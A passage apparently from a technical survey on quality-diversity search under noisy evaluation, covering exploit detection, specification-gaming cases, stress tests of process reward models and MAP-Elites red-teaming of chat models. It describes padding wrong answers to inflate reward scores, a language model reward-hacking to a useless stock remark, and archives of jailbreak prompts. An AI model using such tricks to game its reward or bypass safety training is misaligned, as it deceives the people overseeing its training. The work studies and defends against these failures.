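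On Walker, these methods also produced higher corrected QD-scores than earlier ones, although they were designed only to enforce a preference. The evidence was weaker on the six-legged robot. On an artificial task where reproducibility falls steadily as the score rises, the versions based on archive-sampling did not reach exactly the requested trade-off between the two, probably because they gave each solution too few trials to estimate its variability well. On another task, with a high-scoring but unreliable peak, they avoided the peak when the preference required it.

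Preferring reproducible solutions may favour exploits. Sims's towers fall over in much the same way every time, while a walker's steps vary, so a tower could replace a slightly faster walker. Flageat and colleagues also note that reproducibility differs from robustness. A reproducible gait repeats under its training conditions, but it may fail when the friction changes, and even more easily on a physical robot.

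### A re-testing procedure

The steps below combine these methods for a designer with a noisy evaluator.

1. Before the search, test a few dozen varied solutions 50 times each to estimate the noise in the score and the descriptor. Make the cells several times wider than the descriptor noise, if the archive can still separate the behaviours that matter.
2. During the search, spend about a quarter of the evaluations on re-tests and keep several solutions per cell. If evaluations are expensive and the descriptor noise is small, use Deep-Grid instead.
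3. After the search, test every elite again under fresh random conditions, 512 times if the budget allows, and build the corrected archive. Keep the individual results, since averages can hide falls and split behaviour.
4. Choose a few finalists and test them again on trials that played no part in choosing them.
5. Inspect the finalists for exploits, especially those whose scores barely changed on re-testing.

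The fourth step is necessary because choosing among re-tested elites brings back a little of the original bias. If 1,000 elites are equally good and each has had 50 trials, the highest average will still exceed the true mean by about 0.46 standard deviations of the single-trial noise. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This scoring used a tenth of the resources the search did. The remaining error was still as large as a typical improvement, so separating closely matched finalists may take several hundred fresh trials.

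The designer should report coverage and QD-score before and after correction, the QD-score loss, and the share of elites that stayed in their original cells. The report should also give the number of re-tests per elite, whether the corrected values are medians or averages, and the total number of evaluations, including re-tests. For each finalist, it should give the average score on fresh trials, the standard error of that average, and the share of trials that failed.

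## Inspecting a filled archive for exploits

Re-testing removes lucky elites but keeps exploits that work every time. A designer has to look for those in the archive, which can take a long time. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes an archive of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot. Watching each gait for five seconds would take about 18 hours, so the designer needs ways to choose which elites to watch first.

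### An inspection procedure

The procedure below puts together checks that researchers have made in separate cases. It does not come from a published protocol.

1. Before the search, list the cells that should stay empty and write down why.
2. Make the program record the parent and the evaluation time of every candidate that enters the archive. Also record a few quantities that neither the score nor the descriptor uses, such as peak force and energy.
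3. After the search, check whether any of the listed cells hold an elite.
4. For each elite, subtract the median score of the adjacent cells from its own score. Flag the largest leads.
5. Map the score and the extra quantities across the archive, and flag places where they change suddenly between adjacent cells.
6. Replay the flagged elites from the first moment of the trial, along with a random sample of the others.
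7. Trace each suspect back to the mutation where the suspicious behaviour first appeared, then replay the other descendants of that mutant.
8. Run the suspects in a second evaluator, such as another physics engine, the same engine with shorter time steps, or a separately written scoring program.

The designer has to list the impossible cells before looking at the filled archive because, as Lehman and colleagues warn, people overestimate after the event how predictable a result was. A designer who sees a filled cell may quickly think of a reason why it was always possible. Past cases can suggest what to list and record. Lehman and colleagues published 32 anecdotes, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented.

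Comparing neighbouring cells can reveal an isolated exploit but miss exploits that fill the whole archive. The real gaits of the invented walking robots from the section on axes score 22, 30, 34, 25 and 12 along the foot-contact axis, so adjacent cells differ by at most 13. If a gait that exploits the glitch fills only the first cell, its score of 60 stands out because it is 30 above its neighbour's. If such gaits fill all five cells, they score 60, 55, 50, 40 and 28, and adjacent cells differ by at most 12, slightly less than with the real gaits. The recorded forces would still reveal the glitch, because they all exceed twenty times the robot's weight.

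Tracing an elite's ancestry requires the log, because MAP-Elites deletes the elites it replaces. Searching nearby cells is not enough, since an elite may descend from a solution in a distant cell, which Mouret and Clune call "goal switching". Some exploits also spread without inheritance. When one of GenProg's candidate programs deleted the files containing the correct answers, unrelated programs got perfect scores too. The evaluation times would have shown when the perfect scores began, even though the programs' ancestry would have looked normal.

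A second evaluator is most useful against flaws in the simulator. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, a soft-robot simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer blocks. The search produced tiny robots whose lowest blocks sank into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed the blocks back out, which made the robots vibrate and move quickly across the ground. Shorter time steps would probably have stopped them. But a second physics engine would not expose Sims's falling towers, because they exploited the score rather than a flaw in the simulator.

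A solution can also fail in the second evaluator without being an exploit. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature.

### The robot that walked on its elbows

The best-known surprise in a MAP-Elites archive was a solution in a cell that the archive's designers had thought impossible to fill. Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to choose from if it was later damaged. Each of the archive's six axes measured the share of time that one leg touched the ground, which the simulator checked every 30 milliseconds. Each axis had five values (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), so the archive had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in a chosen direction in five seconds. After 40 million evaluations, roughly 83% of the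 cells were filled.

One cell required all six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. Lehman and colleagues recount that the team assumed no robot could walk that way, but the search filled the cell. When the team watched the video, they saw the robot flip onto its back and walk on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The evaluation ignored the first few tenths of a second so that it measured the settled gait and not the starting position. The robot could therefore use its feet while turning over without registering any contact. Sims had used a similar settling period to stop his towers from scoring by falling. In Cully and colleagues' simulator, the settling period helped a robot qualify for a cell that it might not have reached if all five seconds had counted.

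The coarse axis may also have made the cell easier to reach. If the program rounded each measurement to the nearest of the five values, a foot could touch the ground for up to 12.5% of the time, or about 0.6 seconds, and its contact time would still be recorded as zero. The robot might then have reached the cell even if its first moments had counted. A designer should check which measurements fall in a cell before listing it as impossible.

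Whether elbow walking is an exploit depends on the purpose of the archive's axes. Lehman and colleagues list it under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", in the part of their collection about results that exceeded expectations. The score rewarded moving forward, which the robot did, and nothing in their account suggests a fault in the physics. A robot with damaged feet might need such a gait.

However, Cully and colleagues introduce this kind of axis as a measure of "how much each leg is involved in a gait". The elbow walker used its legs, but its descriptor recorded no leg contact. This counts as gaming the descriptor only if the designer wanted to measure leg use rather than foot contact.

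The gait would also have been hard to measure on the physical robot, which estimated its speed with a camera mounted on its back. When damage made the robot flip over, the distance estimate could be wrong by several metres in either direction. Cully and colleagues replaced every reading below zero or above two metres with zero. A working elbow gait might therefore have counted as a failure, and a false reading of one metre would have been accepted.

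Elbow walking seems best described as a real gait with a misleading label. The designer could keep it and add an axis for the body's orientation. Cully and colleagues tried such axes in other archives, recording how often the body tilted each way. These axes would probably have separated upside-down robots from upright ones.

### The gripper that would not stay shut

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around.

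The robot arm pushed the box towards its base and drew its closed gripper in behind the box. It then swept quickly across the table and struck the box at an angle that forced the gripper's fingers apart. The fingers gripped the box, and the arm could carry it to a wide range of positions.

Lehman and colleagues class this case as "unintended debugging", although the arm, like the elbow walker, got around a supposed limit by physical means. The two cases differ in what the researchers wanted. Cully and colleagues wanted as many gaits as possible, so an extra one was welcome. Ecarlat and colleagues had removed grasping from the task by blocking the gripper's own movement, but an outside force could still open the fingers, and the search found a way to grasp anyway. Whether the trick would work on a physical arm depends on how firmly its motors hold the fingers shut.

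In an experiment of this kind, the designer can find suspicious cells by building one archive with the part working and another with it disabled, then marking the cells that the first archive filled only by using that part. If the second archive also fills any of these cells, its elites there should be the first to watch.

An unexpectedly slow search can also be a warning. When Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for another robot arm in a modified simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was disabled. The arm had been reaching its targets by whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot.

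### Too many perfect scores

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search, though not a QD algorithm, to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. A landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the braking pressure on the drums. The score favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

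Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so the physics simulator seemed the likely cause. Its force calculation could overflow, which means that a number too large to store rolled over to zero. A 16-bit counter, for example, holds values from 0 to 65,535, so 65,536 becomes 0. Some solutions produced a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, and they received the score for a perfectly gentle landing.

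The warning signs in Feldt's case were the speed of the search and the quality of its results. An archive can also show nearly perfect scores in cells whose solutions have little in common, which is another warning sign. Suppose a designer sorts brake controllers by their peak pressure and by how quickly the pressure rises. Too little pressure lets the aircraft run off the deck and too much damages it, so scores should fall as controllers move away from the best compromise. If controllers at opposite corners of the archive all score 99 out of 100, the score probably no longer depends on how they brake. An overflow could cause this, since many different controllers can produce an excessive force.

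The sign is weaker when a task has many correct answers. A hundred different sorting programs may pass every test because they all sort correctly or because the tests are poor. In one experiment, GenProg made a sorting program return an empty list, which passed because none of its numbers were out of order. Checking the outputs on fresh inputs would distinguish the two cases.

A suspected exploit can also turn out to be a valid solution. Babak Hodjat's system evolved rules for selecting which of several input signals to pass on, and some solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected an exploit, but when they tested a solution on every possible input, it passed every test. The solution needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the system evaluated them.

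### Searching for bugs on purpose

Some researchers deliberately use diversity to look for faults. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, tested the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Their method, RAID, uses reinforcement learning to train attacking players one at a time. It keeps a list of the strategies they find, recording the type of shot and the position it came from. A new player gets no reward for repeating a listed type of shot within two metres of its recorded position, so it has to find another way to score.

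RAID's list does a similar job to an archive, although RAID is not MAP-Elites. Twenty ordinary training runs found only two strategies, with nine runs settling on one and eleven on the other. RAID found both and eight more. When Fuchs and colleagues showed the first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. This is good evidence that the method can rediscover real exploits, but the study does not report how many known exploits RAID missed.

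RAID also exposed a mistake in the researchers' software, which recorded a strategy only when a player took a shot and so missed the goals that some players scored without one. Human testers still have to decide which strategies are exploits and whether a fix has worked. Two RAID runs with different random seeds found partly different strategies, so an exploit may be missing from a later run even though it still works.

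Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, used MAP-Elites to search for starting conditions in which trained controllers did badly, such as difficult terrain for a two-legged walker. They kept each controller fixed, and the archive sorted the conditions by how the controller behaved. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing, with ten runs of 5,000 tests each. MDPFuzz is a tool made for testing such controllers.

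| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Spacecraft landing | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Taxi on a grid | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method to beat random testing on all three tasks. On the landing task, it also found failures in 189% more cells than random testing did, but it had no clear advantage in cells covered on the other two. The landing result may overstate the variety of faults, because the final states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then crashed into the same edge of the terrain. Exploits in different cells of an archive may likewise share a cause, so a designer should group them by cause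 before counting bugs.

*Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) automated the check for impossible cells. Its program stores every new position a player reaches in a game level, returns to promising positions and explores from there with random actions. It then flags any position more than three metres from the game's navigation mesh, a map of where characters should be able to walk, as unexpected.

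The researchers planted two bugs in a small level, one that let players climb a boundary wall and fall off the map, and one that let them enter a solid block. The program consistently found both. It also covered a level 1.5 kilometres square in ten hours on one machine. It clearly outperformed random exploration and a curiosity-driven learning method in coverage, but that comparison didn't measure the number of bugs found. When the program always returned to positions near unvisited parts of the mesh, it covered the mesh fastest but discovered far fewer positions in total. A search for exploits therefore shouldn't concentrate only on places where the designer expects players to go.

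A search may also reach a bug without anyone noticing. *CCPT* (2022) reports that in its game-testing experiments, agents driven only by curiosity ran into ten bugs, but the system highlighted just three of them.

### Exploits with ordinary scores in ordinary cells

Most of these checks look for something unusual, so they miss exploits that resemble their neighbours. For example, the gentler version of the walking robot's glitch, which moves at 26 centimetres a second, can replace the real walk, which scores 25, in a cell whose neighbours score 34 and 12. The glitch beats the median of its neighbours by 3, compared with 2 for the walk. The designer expected this cell to fill, and the glitch's peak force, four times the robot's weight, is only slightly above that of the real gaits.

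Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always presented the two alternately, so a network could succeed by reversing its last response. The high scores looked like learning, but the researchers became suspicious because the networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Randomising the order of the objects solved the problem. Ordinary-looking elites could be tested in the same way, by changing something that should make no difference to an intended solution and seeing which scores collapse.

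Replaying a random sample can find exploits that none of the other checks flag. If a share p of the unflagged elites are exploits, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, the designer has to replay 59 randomly chosen elites if 5% are exploits, and 299 if 1% are. A sample of either size would almost certainly miss a single exploit among 13,000 elites. These figures assume that the designer recognises every exploit on sight.

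## Using an archive to stress-test a reward model, and what coverage proves

A designer can also look for exploits before relying on an evaluator, by searching for solutions that it scores too highly and keeping the worst case of each kind in the archive. Each exploit found reveals a weakness the designer can fix, but an empty cell is harder to interpret because the search may have missed an exploit.

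*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) applies this approach to evaluators of mathematical reasoning. A process reward model is a neural network that reads a solution and scores each step between 0 and 1. A program combines the step scores into one score for the whole solution, for example by taking the average or minimum. Developers use these scores to choose among a language model's answers and to train the language model, so a wrong solution with a high score can harm both selection and training.

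### Making correct solutions wrong

Shihab and Afrin started from correct solutions to GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Their edits changed the final answer to a wrong one, and most added text as well. A program checked the answer before and after each edit. If S is the score of a whole solution, the gain of an edit is

gain = max(0, S(edited solution) − S(original solution)),

which counts only if the original answer was right and the edited one is wrong. Any edit with a gain above zero is an exploit.

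The archive had two axes, the type of edit and its size. The five types were drawing a confident but unjustified conclusion, adding steps that appear to check the work, presenting the wrong result in formal mathematical language, changing the final number to a nearby one, and repeating the wrong answer. Size had five levels, based on measures such as the number of checking steps added. For each solution, MAP-Elites started with one edit of each type and then made 40 mutations, which changed the type or moved the size by one level. It kept the edit with the highest gain in each of the 25 cells.

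The table shows the results for two openly available models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ("Qwen" below) and one from the RLHFlow project. MATH-500 is a set of harder problems.

| Model | Problems | Solutions attacked | Exploits, average score | Cells with an exploit, average score | Largest gain, average score | Exploits, minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 107 | 44 | 10 of 25 | 0.294 | 1 |
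| Qwen | MATH-500 | 82 | 41 | 8 of 25 | 0.232 | 19 |
| RLHFlow | GSM8K | 107 | 645 | 25 of 25 | 0.005 | 675 |

The 44 exploits on GSM8K came from 4,815 evaluated edits and affected 18 of the 107 solutions. Only four solutions gained more than 0.1, and three of those gained more than 0.2. An earlier run on 67 solutions had similar results, with 16 exploits when the program averaged the step scores and none when it took the minimum.

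### How padding raises an average

Most of the exploits added checking steps to a wrong solution. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and the edit adds m steps with an average score of ū. The new average is (k·r̄ + m·ū)/(k + m), and subtracting r̄ gives the change:

change in average = m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Padding therefore raises the average whenever the added steps score better than the existing ones.

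For example, a correct solution might have four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.8. Changing the answer to a wrong one lowers the last step to 0.4 and the average to 0.75. Adding four checking steps that score 0.95 each then raises the average by 4/8 × (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.10, to 0.85, so the wrong solution outscores the correct one by 0.05. Two added steps would have been enough. But this padding can't lift the average above 0.95, so it can't make a wrong solution outscore a correct one that averages more than that.

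In this example, the minimum falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when the answer changes. Adding steps can't raise it, because the step that scored 0.4 is still there.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had already derived the formula for averages. They added redundant steps to solutions without changing the answers, and Qwen's score rose by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. The later study's test is harder because the score has to rise even though the answer has become wrong.

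Shihab and Afrin first thought the added text needed to be deceptive. As a control, they repeated the search with five plainer edits. Three damaged the reasoning by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two added empty filler or restated the goal. All five also added 2 to the final number to make the answer wrong. All 47 exploits the search found came from the filler and the restatements, so padding evidently works whether or not it is worded as verification.

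The control also suggests being careful when counting weaknesses. Exploits in ten cells could look like ten separate flaws, but padding may explain most of them.

### When the minimum fails

An edit can still raise the minimum by rewriting the lowest-scoring step. In the example above, that is the last step, so if the changed answer had scored 0.7 instead of 0.4, the minimum would have risen from 0.6 to 0.7. On MATH-500, taking the minimum left 19 exploits, nearly half as many as averaging, although the largest gain was only 0.020.

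In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a much worse failure in the same Qwen model. They too scored solutions by the minimum. The model held up well at first. When they inserted 100 tokens (words or parts of words) optimised to raise the scores of flawed solutions, the average score on new problems fell from 0.287 to 0.245. They then trained a small language model on competition problems, with Qwen's score as its only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the same introductory remark and no mathematics.

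Such a remark contains no error for the reward model to penalize. Shihab and Afrin's grid has no cell for this exploit, because all their edits keep the original reasoning, with changes or additions. An archive can only cover the kinds of attack that its axes and mutations allow.

### Many exploits with tiny gains

The search filled every cell of the RLHFlow archive with an exploit, compared with 40% of the cells for Qwen. But RLHFlow's largest gain was 0.005, more than fifty times smaller than Qwen's, so ignoring gains below 0.01 would remove every exploit from its archive. Coverage alone would still make RLHFlow appear to be the weaker model. Shihab and Afrin recommend reporting results at several thresholds, together with the median and largest gains.

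They also scored each model's exploits with the other model. All of Qwen's exploits raised RLHFlow's score too, and 93% of RLHFlow's raised Qwen's. Any rise counted, however small, so this shows that both models respond to the same edits but not that both are badly affected.

A test of another model, Skywork-o1, found no exploits, but only because the program failed to read the model's scores and recorded zero every time. Shihab and Afrin discarded the result. Before trusting an empty archive, a designer should check that the program records sensible, varying scores on a few known examples.

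### What coverage proves

Suppose the designer now repairs the model and wants to know how safe it is. Coverage of the original archive can't answer this, whether it counts the cells the search visited or the cells where it found an exploit. Shihab and Afrin instead use ρ, the share of cells in which the designer has established that no exploit gains more than a small amount ε after the repair. Call these the secured cells. For the remaining cells, let U be the largest possible gain before the repair, and let ζ be the largest increase that the repair caused in any of them. Three limits follow:

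- The share of cells where some exploit gains more than ε is at most 1 − ρ.
- The worst gain in each cell, averaged over all cells, is at most ρ·ε + (1 − ρ)·(U + ζ).
- The worst gain in any cell is at most the larger of ε and U + ζ.

Coverage tightens the limits on the share and the average. It does not appear in the limit on the worst case.

For example, suppose 24 of 25 cells are secure at ε = 0.02, an exploit in the last cell gains 0.30, and the repair did no harm there. Then at most 4% of cells are bad. The average gain is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.30 ≈ 0.03, but the worst gain is still 0.30.

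The average is useful if future solutions will be spread evenly over the cells. If some cells are more likely than others, the designer can weight the average by those likelihoods. But a language model trained against the reward model will tend to move towards whatever scores highest, so a single bad cell may matter more than the other 24.

No formula based on coverage alone can guarantee any reduction in the worst gain, let alone one proportional to coverage, until every cell is secure. Shihab and Afrin show this with a simple case. Suppose every cell contains an exploit with the same gain, and the repair removes all but one of them. The worst gain is unchanged, however many cells there were.

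They illustrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known gains, a few high and most low. The largest gain was 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair then reduced the gain to 0.0167 in every cell MAP-Elites had reached. The last column of the table gives the proportional rule's prediction, 1 − coverage + 0.0167.

| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst gain left | Proportional rule |
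|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

At 96% coverage, about 23 cells remained uncovered, and one of them had a gain of 0.616, more than ten times the prediction. Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst gain. The repair in this test was perfect by construction, so the test shows how the arithmetic works but is not evidence that retraining a real model would go as well.

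Establishing ε is also hard on a real model. A search that finds no exploit in a cell doesn't prove that the cell has none, because the cell may contain thousands of wordings the search never tried.

### Bounding the worst case

A limit on the worst gain that improves with more testing needs two further assumptions. The designer must be able to measure the distance between any two attacks, including the problem, the original solution and the wording of the edit. The gain must also change gradually, so that two attacks at distance d differ in gain by at most L·d for some known number L. (Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.)

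Now suppose the designer has tested a set of attacks on the repaired model and none of them gains more than ε. Let r be the covering radius, the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. Any untested attack lies within r of a tested attack, so its gain can be at most L·r higher:

worst gain ≤ ε + L·r.

Shihab and Afrin tried this formula on Qwen's archive. They counted a change in the type of edit as a distance of 1 and each level of size as 0.25, estimated L as 0.46, and assumed the repair would achieve ε = 0.02. Testing the top 20 cells left out one type of edit, so r was 1 and the limit was 0.02 + 0.46 = 0.48. That limit is useless because the largest gain before the repair was only 0.294. Testing all 25 cells reduced r to 0 and the limit to 0.02.

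By the same arithmetic, five well-spaced cells would do better than those 20, because spacing matters more here than the number of cells tested. If the designer tested only the middle size of each type, no cell would be more than 0.5 away from a tested one, and the limit would be 0.25.

None of these figures is a guarantee, because the true L may be higher than the largest value observed and 25 cells do not cover every problem and wording. Shihab and Afrin present the figures only as an illustration.

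### Random search did as well

MAP-Elites was not the best way to find the exploits. The table shows how many of the 25 cells each method filled with exploits in Qwen when every method had 45 evaluations per solution.

| Method | Share of cells with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Random edits | 48% |
| Trying every cell | 48% |
| MAP-Elites | 40% |
| Search for the single largest gain | 12% |

A later comparison on 54 problems gave similar results. Trying every cell reached 48%, random edits and MAP-Elites each reached 40%, and the single-objective search reached 18%. Trying every cell also had the highest average gain per problem, at 0.024 compared with 0.021 for MAP-Elites.

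With 45 evaluations and 25 cells, a program can try every cell once and have 20 evaluations left. MAP-Elites moves between cells by mutation and often revisits them. In the first run it reached only about 18 of the 25 cells for each solution. Trying every cell would be impractical on a grid of 100,000 cells, but the study did not test a larger grid on a real model.

The comparison does support looking for variety, since all three methods that spread their tests over the grid found exploits in more cells than the search for the largest gain did. But it gives no reason to prefer MAP-Elites. Shihab and Afrin accept this and claim only that an archive sorted by type and size makes the failures easier to audit, though a designer could also sort the results of random edits into the same grid afterwards.

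### Repairing the model

Archived exploits did not turn out to be better training data either. In the main test, Shihab and Afrin searched 53 problems for exploits and retrained Qwen on them. The training adjusted a small set of added weights so that each correct solution would outscore its edited version by a margin, while a second loss term kept the model's scores on unedited solutions from drifting. They then attacked the retrained model on 54 other problems and compared the results with those of the same attacks on the original model.

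They repeated the repair with attacks from other sources. The table gives ranges over two or three training runs with different random seeds.

| Training data | Attack pairs | Problems with an exploit, of 54 | Average gain per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 8 | 0.0212 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 20 | 2–4 | 0.0060–0.0092 |
| Random attacks | 13 | 2 | 0.0043–0.0048 |
| Attacks from every cell | 13 | 2 | 0.0042–0.0048 |
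| Strongest attacks only | 13 | 2 | 0.0048–0.0053 |
| Unedited solutions only | – | 8 | 0.0212 |

Training on random attacks worked at least as well as training on the archive, with fewer examples. Training on unedited solutions had no effect, so the improvement came from training on attacks, whether random or from the archive.

The repair was also incomplete. Training on the archive reduced the largest gain from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst remaining exploit was still more than half as strong as the worst one before. The exploit counts for an earlier, simpler repair look better, falling from 44 to 1 on GSM8K and from 41 to 0 on MATH-500, but they do not come from matched attacks on the same problems before and after the repair.

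Retraining had mixed effects on the model's ordinary work. The chance that a correct solution outscored a corrupted one rose from 88% to between 92% and 94%. But the scores became less accurate as estimates of correctness, because they rose for both correct and corrupted solutions.

All 20 exploits in the archive used for training came from adding checking steps, so the test could not show whether the repair protects against other types of edit. Shihab and Afrin also tried new wordings, but these worked on only two of the 54 problems even before the repair, too few to support a conclusion.

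### Archives of prompts that elicit unsafe replies

Researchers had already used archives to look for failures in chat models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, then test them by trying to provoke unsafe replies, which is called red-teaming. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that provoke such replies, both to diagnose a model's weaknesses and to provide examples for retraining it. Its archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of request.

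After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the archived prompts had succeeded against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All of these models are now old. Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

The archive was more useful here than in the reward-model study. Samvelyan and colleagues' method had more success than a version that ignored stored prompts and another that mutated each prompt only within its own cell. A program can try all 25 edits but not every possible prompt, so a search over prompts gains more from building on those already found in other cells.

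To keep its prompts varied, however, the method has to discard new ones that resemble their parents too closely. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a standard measure of overlap between the prompts nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing a few effective prompts in many cells, much as padding filled several cells of the reward-model archive.

The retraining experiment shows why a repaired model needs a fresh search. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2, retrained the model on 12 of them and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 unseen prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the new archive reached 39%. The unseen prompts came from searches against the old model, whereas the new search could adapt to the retrained one. New searches had also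 found weaknesses in image classifiers retrained on fooling images.

The judge can also be wrong, so some entries in an archive of exploits may be its errors rather than failures of the model under test. In a separate experiment on cybersecurity, an automated evaluation counted every archived prompt as a success, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains several language models, each specialising in some of the styles, to write the prompts. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles. On three target models, the method filled 96% to 98% of the cells, while Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66% of the same grid.

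A cell counts as filled whatever the quality of its prompt, so 96% coverage doesn't mean that 96% of the attacks succeeded. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm score between about 0.62 and 0.86 out of 1, depending on the target. An empty cell means only that the search produced no prompt that the judges assigned to it, which isn't evidence of safety.

The same judges guided the attackers' training and sorted their prompts in the evaluation, so the attackers could have learned to satisfy those particular judges. Wang and colleagues checked this for the style axis by having an independent model sort the same prompts again. The QD-scores fell by 2% to 10%, and their method still scored higher than the two other training methods they rechecked. They kept the original harm scores, so the check could not reveal prompts that had fooled the harm judge. They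 also note that a different list of styles could change the scores, and leave testing this systematically to future work.

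## Judging whether diversity pressure has multiplied the exploits

In the equal-budget test on reward models, every method that spread its tests over the grid found exploits in more cells than the search for the single largest gain. A designer might conclude that diversity pressure, meaning the rules in a search that favour variety, multiplies exploits. This could mean three different things:

- The search finds more distinct exploits.
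- Exploits make up a larger share of the solutions it returns.
- The designer ends up choosing an exploit more often.

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a designer runs an ordinary optimiser and MAP-Elites ten times each on the walking robot. The optimiser returns one gait per run, and six of the ten are the same glitch. MAP-Elites returns 100 elites per run, 30 of them exploits of four kinds, and an exploit has the highest score every time. (These numbers are invented.)

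| | Optimiser | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct exploits found | 1 | 4 |
| Share of returned solutions that are exploits | 60% | 30% |
| Runs in which the top scorer is an exploit | 60% | 100% |

MAP-Elites here gives worse results to a designer who always takes the top scorer but better results to one who picks an elite at random. The reward-model test is evidence only about the number of distinct exploits, and it is weak evidence because padding may explain most of the cells it counted.

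### A thousand fooling images

The best-known archive of exploits comes from image recognition. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) attacked two neural networks that sort images into classes. AlexNet had learned from 1.3 million photographs to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. LeNet recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For each image, a network outputs a percentage confidence in every class. Nguyen and colleagues used this confidence as the score, hoping to evolve pictures that people would recognise too.

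Their version of MAP-Elites had one cell per class. It picked a stored image at random, mutated it and showed it to the network. The new image replaced the stored one in every class where the network gave it higher confidence. Unlike in ordinary MAP-Elites, each candidate competed for all 1,000 cells at once, so one exploit could take several cells without mutating again.

The search represented images in two ways. The first stored every pixel separately and began with random noise. The second used a small network that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used such networks to evolve recognisable pictures, and AlexNet's labels for these often matched the visitors' own. So the search could in principle have found intended solutions, at least for some classes.

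| Classifier | Image representation | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | raw pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | pattern-generating network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | raw pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | pattern-generating network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Most of these images were unrecognisable. AlexNet's confidence in the pattern images was about as high as its confidence in real photographs that it classified correctly, for which the median was 86.7%. Even with raw pixels, the search found images that AlexNet assigned to 45 classes with at least 99% confidence.

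Many pattern images contained some feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. An image can score highly without showing the whole object, because it only needs features that set its class apart from the others. A few images did resemble their class, and a companion paper examined the creative side of the method.

An archive can fill a thousand cells with fewer than a thousand distinct exploits. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the winning images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Other runs produced different images for the same classes, so there was more than one way to fool the network, but they did not count how many.

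#### A second network, and three at once

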